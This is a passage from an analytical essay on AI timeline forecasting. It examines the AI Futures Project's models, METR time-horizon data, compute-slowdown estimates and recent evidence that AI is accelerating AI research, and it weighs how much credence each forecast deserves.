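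Kokotajlo has a better claim to credit, since he named 2030 in 2020 and wrote down his inputs. But the people who ran Cotra's framework or similar models got medians up to sixty years apart, so one of them was likely to come fairly close to almost any date this century. A reader who studied the competing inputs in 2020 and preferred Kokotajlo's can fairly treat his success as the success of a method they chose in advance. Anyone who discovered him later has to guess how convincing his inputs would have seemed in 2020, which is hard to do honestly after watching six years of rapid progress.

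## What the record implies for today's timeline models

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now publishes one of the most detailed timeline models. The group first became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might automate its own development and surpass people by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, defends Cotra's framework. The group has since replaced the model behind the scenario. The new model does not rely on comparisons with the brain, but it still needs an estimate of how far AI has to go, which is still the hardest input to measure.

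### A requirement taken from benchmarks

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg with a surprisingly good record for their time. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues think forecasters now have better evidence than the brain, because AI systems can already do enough that their performance can be extrapolated.

Their calculation begins with projections of the leading company's compute and research staff. The model uses these to estimate how fast software research will advance, allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find and AI taking over more of the work. Multiplying the software gains by training compute gives effective compute for each year. The forecaster then extends the past relation between effective compute and METR's time horizon, and picks the horizon at which AI would count as an Automated Coder, meaning a leading AI company would rather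 lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecast is the year when effective compute reaches the level that corresponds to that horizon.

A second stage tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. Faster coding helps less and less during this stage because the company runs short of compute for experiments. A third stage estimates how quickly such AI researchers would improve AI further.

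The team says openly that it measured some inputs and guessed others. One of the guesses is the horizon that defines an Automated Coder. In December 2025 Kokotajlo did not know whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether AI would need a horizon of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, a gap of about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months and six years if it doubles every seven. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had conceded that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty about compute when he doubted that any amount of hardware would make old methods work.

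### Doublings that get shorter

In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in physics, published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. One of the main targets was a version in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together, however many there are, finish within

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

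The table shows what this does to a forecast when the first doubling takes five months, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Doublings still needed | Wait if every doubling takes five months | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

Going from twenty doublings to forty makes the requirement a million times higher but adds only five months in the last column. titotal objected that the forecast therefore hardly depended on what AI could already do, and that neither theory nor METR's data justified the curve. This insensitivity is a more extreme form of the robustness that Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec claimed, and it comes entirely from the assumed shape of the trend.

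The modellers accepted some of titotal's corrections but kept the accelerating curve as a possibility. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential trend never does. That is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upward one day, but it leaves open whether the bend will come before AI automates coding and how sharp it will be.

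The assumption still matters a great deal in the newer model. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a purely exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, although using the faster growth seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a wider range, with this one setting able to move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2049. Its model has eight parameters, compared with thirty-three in the AI Futures model. Its author hoped that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range, but a reader replied that such measurements might not be much more precise.

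The December 2025 model also put full automation of coding later than its predecessor had, moving the date from January 2027 to December 2031 under Eli Lifland's median settings. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and it had a bug in how it filled in the years between present systems and full automation. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the need for experimental compute, and revised parameters each added about a year. The team says these modeling changes affected its views more than new evidence did. Cotra's median had similarly moved by a decade in 2022, mostly through further thought.

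### Adding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement. Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Together these give a wait of twenty-one months. The next table changes one of his inputs at a time, with the wait counted from mid-August 2026.

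| Input changed | New value | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3½ months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Uplift required | 200 | October 2029 |

A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by seventeen months, and doubling the doubling time delays it by twenty-one. Because the remaining gap to the requirement is small, no single change in the table moves the date by more than two years.

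The rate comes from weak data. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second was an average from a later survey. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time, partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

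The other new method uses revenue. The forecaster relates the leading developer's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and then guesses how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every fifteen ECI points. Revenue is well measured, but companies can also earn more by serving more customers or raising their margins, and nobody knows the revenue at which coding becomes fully automated.

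All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the team and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is less independent than he said. His reason was that he had guessed the parameters without working out the results, but the same few people chose the thresholds for all three methods, and each method uses the same projections of compute, staff and software progress. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. If the shared projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong, just as an error in Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power would have made five of her six anchors wrong.

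Epoch AI's GATE model stays closer to Cotra's approach. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE takes its training requirement from biological anchors, then adds the effect of AI automating research task by task, as Davidson's model does. Its median settings give human-level AI in 2034. GATE therefore keeps the weakness that the newer models were meant to remove, its dependence on that training requirement. When Crox re-ran Davidson's similar model, replacing only the training requirement moved the date by eight years.

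### If compute stops growing so fast

All these models need a forecast of compute, and past growth may not continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the multiplier from better methods. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, better methods come from experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

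Dividing the second equation by A shows that methods improve at a steady rate only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, then

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and his co-authors infer that ε was constant too. If compute growth halves, the growth of the horizon halves with it.

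They tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the time horizons indirectly, from other benchmarks. A single value of ε, about 0.45, fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute. At that value, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by a little under three. The largest models did slightly worse than this fit predicts, so returns to compute may be diminishing.

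Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They compared the resulting horizons with a simple continuation of the trend.

| Milestone | Delay caused by the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | About 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
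| One-week tasks at 50% success, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

Later milestones suffer more because AI has to cover more of the distance after growth has slowed.

The growth rates of compute and the horizon come from data, though the compute estimates involve guesses about which chips OpenAI used. The calculation predicts only a time horizon, so it needs no estimate of what human-level AI requires, and readers must decide what the horizon means. Its weak point is assuming that only compute limits research. Accounting for human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But Whitfill and his colleagues acknowledge that the second equation would no longer apply if AI systems could do the research and keep improving methods without more compute.

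The trend has also not stayed constant, as the models assume. The seven-month doubling time describes the whole period from 2019, but since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every four months. If growth in compute did not speed up to match, something else also changed. One candidate is the extra training that produced reasoning models. If that was a one-time improvement, the earlier relationship between compute and the horizon could return once companies have exhausted the gains from it.

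### How the newer forecasts have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depended on how they averaged. Grouping predictions into categories gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

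In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then the team had dropped some older predictions from the count and lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. These changes may be reasonable, but the team made them knowing the results. The scenario also had China bringing its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, and the team found no sign of this. Still, being slow by about 25% is a good result for such a detailed scenario, especially since the team had called 2027 its most likely year and its members' median estimates were somewhat later.

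The team's forecasts moved later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 at the end of 2025 to mid-2028 by April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update changed it only slightly. In November, the whole team concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Until then, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

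The main reason was an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic by METR, which examined internal data on performance, compute and staffing and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

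Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The miss is informative because it concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, an effect the team had made much weaker in the model a year earlier to correct *AI 2027*. On this one measure, they now estimate that reality is five months ahead of the original scenario.

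They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implies slower growth than most simulations that match only the November figure. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

How far to move depends on how reliable the measurement is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating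 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that public models alone show much less acceleration, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, though he finds the overall result unsurprising.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a forecaster gave a large speed-up a 4% chance, and METR's method would detect a real one 80% of the time but would also report one by mistake 10% of the time. After METR's report the probability should be

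(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

If the forecaster had started at 20%, the updated probability should be 67%. Keeping only the simulations that match the report treats the probability as 100%. The team can fairly answer that its initial 4% was too low, since a model with so short a record doesn't justify that much confidence in any prediction, and that other evidence also supported a higher probability.

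### Benchmarks and real work

Most of these models depend on METR's time horizon or similar benchmarks, which are becoming harder to use for the strongest systems. Each time the horizon doubles, the test tasks need to be longer, and paying people to complete them for comparison becomes more expensive. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have practically given up measuring the horizon by 2027, just when forecasters would need to know whether the trend was changing.

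METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, whose length METR partly estimated. AI kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Designing tests is part of AI research, so this is evidence against an early date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

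An AI system has different time horizons for different tasks and success rates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of certain software tasks that take people years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the horizon on the same kind of task would be only hours or days. Forecasters who choose different tasks or success rates can therefore get dates years apart.

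*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI's performance on work inside AI companies is a better guide than benchmark scores. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI completes real research tasks of different lengths. Naam puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, at about sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

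Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A fixed factor of 33 would also shift a forecast by only twenty months, since it equals five doublings at one every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the gap is widening. If that continues, forecasters have the growth rate wrong, and shifting their dates by a fixed amount won't correct the error. Four months is too short to establish a trend, though, and employees may hand over harder work as they come to trust the AI more.

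Other forecasters accept the acceleration but not the conclusion. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, which leaves less to attribute to AI. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring, before METR's investigation, still expected human-level AI around the middle of the century.

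### How to use such a forecast

The history of hardware forecasts suggests that computing prices can be projected ten or twenty years ahead with an error of a few years. Such projections are less useful to users of today's models than they were to Moravec's readers, because software accounts for most of the progress in most of the AI Futures simulations. Projections of budgets are less trustworthy than projections of prices, so it is useful to check which company's spending plans a model relies on and how the forecast date would change if the company could not pay for them.

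Timeline models should use a range for the rate at which methods improve, instead of the single value that Cotra used. Whitfill and colleagues used their own model to estimate that methods improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 5.2 years to close at the central rate, 6.6 years at the low end of the interval and 2.8 years at the high end.

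Changing one input at a time also helps a reader decide whether to believe a model's median date. If a setting that nobody has measured can move the date by twenty years, as the shape of the horizon trend can, the median mostly reflects somebody's opinion about that setting. The opinion may be good, but a reader can weigh it directly without running thousands of simulations. Agreement between methods should count for little until the reader has checked which guesses they share.

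The best reason to prefer one modeller to another is a record of dated predictions about the near future. The AI Futures Project has made many and graded them in public, which few others have done. Its grades would be more convincing if the team fixed the list of predictions and the method of averaging before the results came in. Readers also benefit from keeping old versions of a forecast, because the latest page won't show that the same model produced a very different result three months earlier. A forecast of 2027 made in November 2026 deserves little credit for foresight about 2026.

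### Observations that would settle more

The view that compute drives progress and the view that AI now drives its own progress both fit the years up to 2025, because compute, staff and AI's usefulness all grew together. The two views make different predictions for cases where one of the three grows without the others.

| Observation | If compute sets the pace | If AI's own research sets the pace |
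|---|---|---|
| Growth in research compute halves while companies use AI more | Growth in ability roughly halves | Growth in ability slows much less |
| Two companies add compute equally fast, but one relies far more on AI researchers | Similar progress | The heavier user pulls ahead |
| Anthropic publishes its experimental compute since October 2025 | It sped up about as much as progress did | It did not speed up much |

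METR ruled out an acceleration in training compute, but experiments also matter in the equations of Whitfill and his colleagues, and a company can run more of them without training a larger model. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew unusually fast, compute could still explain much of the change.

Testing Naam's objection requires different evidence, namely how fast real-world horizons grow at OpenAI and Google. If those horizons start to double as quickly as METR's, the dates that forecasters get from benchmarks are too early by a fixed amount. If the horizons keep growing slowly while benchmark scores rise quickly, forecasters who take their requirement from benchmarks have made a new version of Moravec's mistake, by measuring something that machines can match well before they can do the job.

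The November forecast will also be tested soon, though perhaps not conclusively. The team now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible, and it is urging companies to pause. If companies pause and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the date was wrong.
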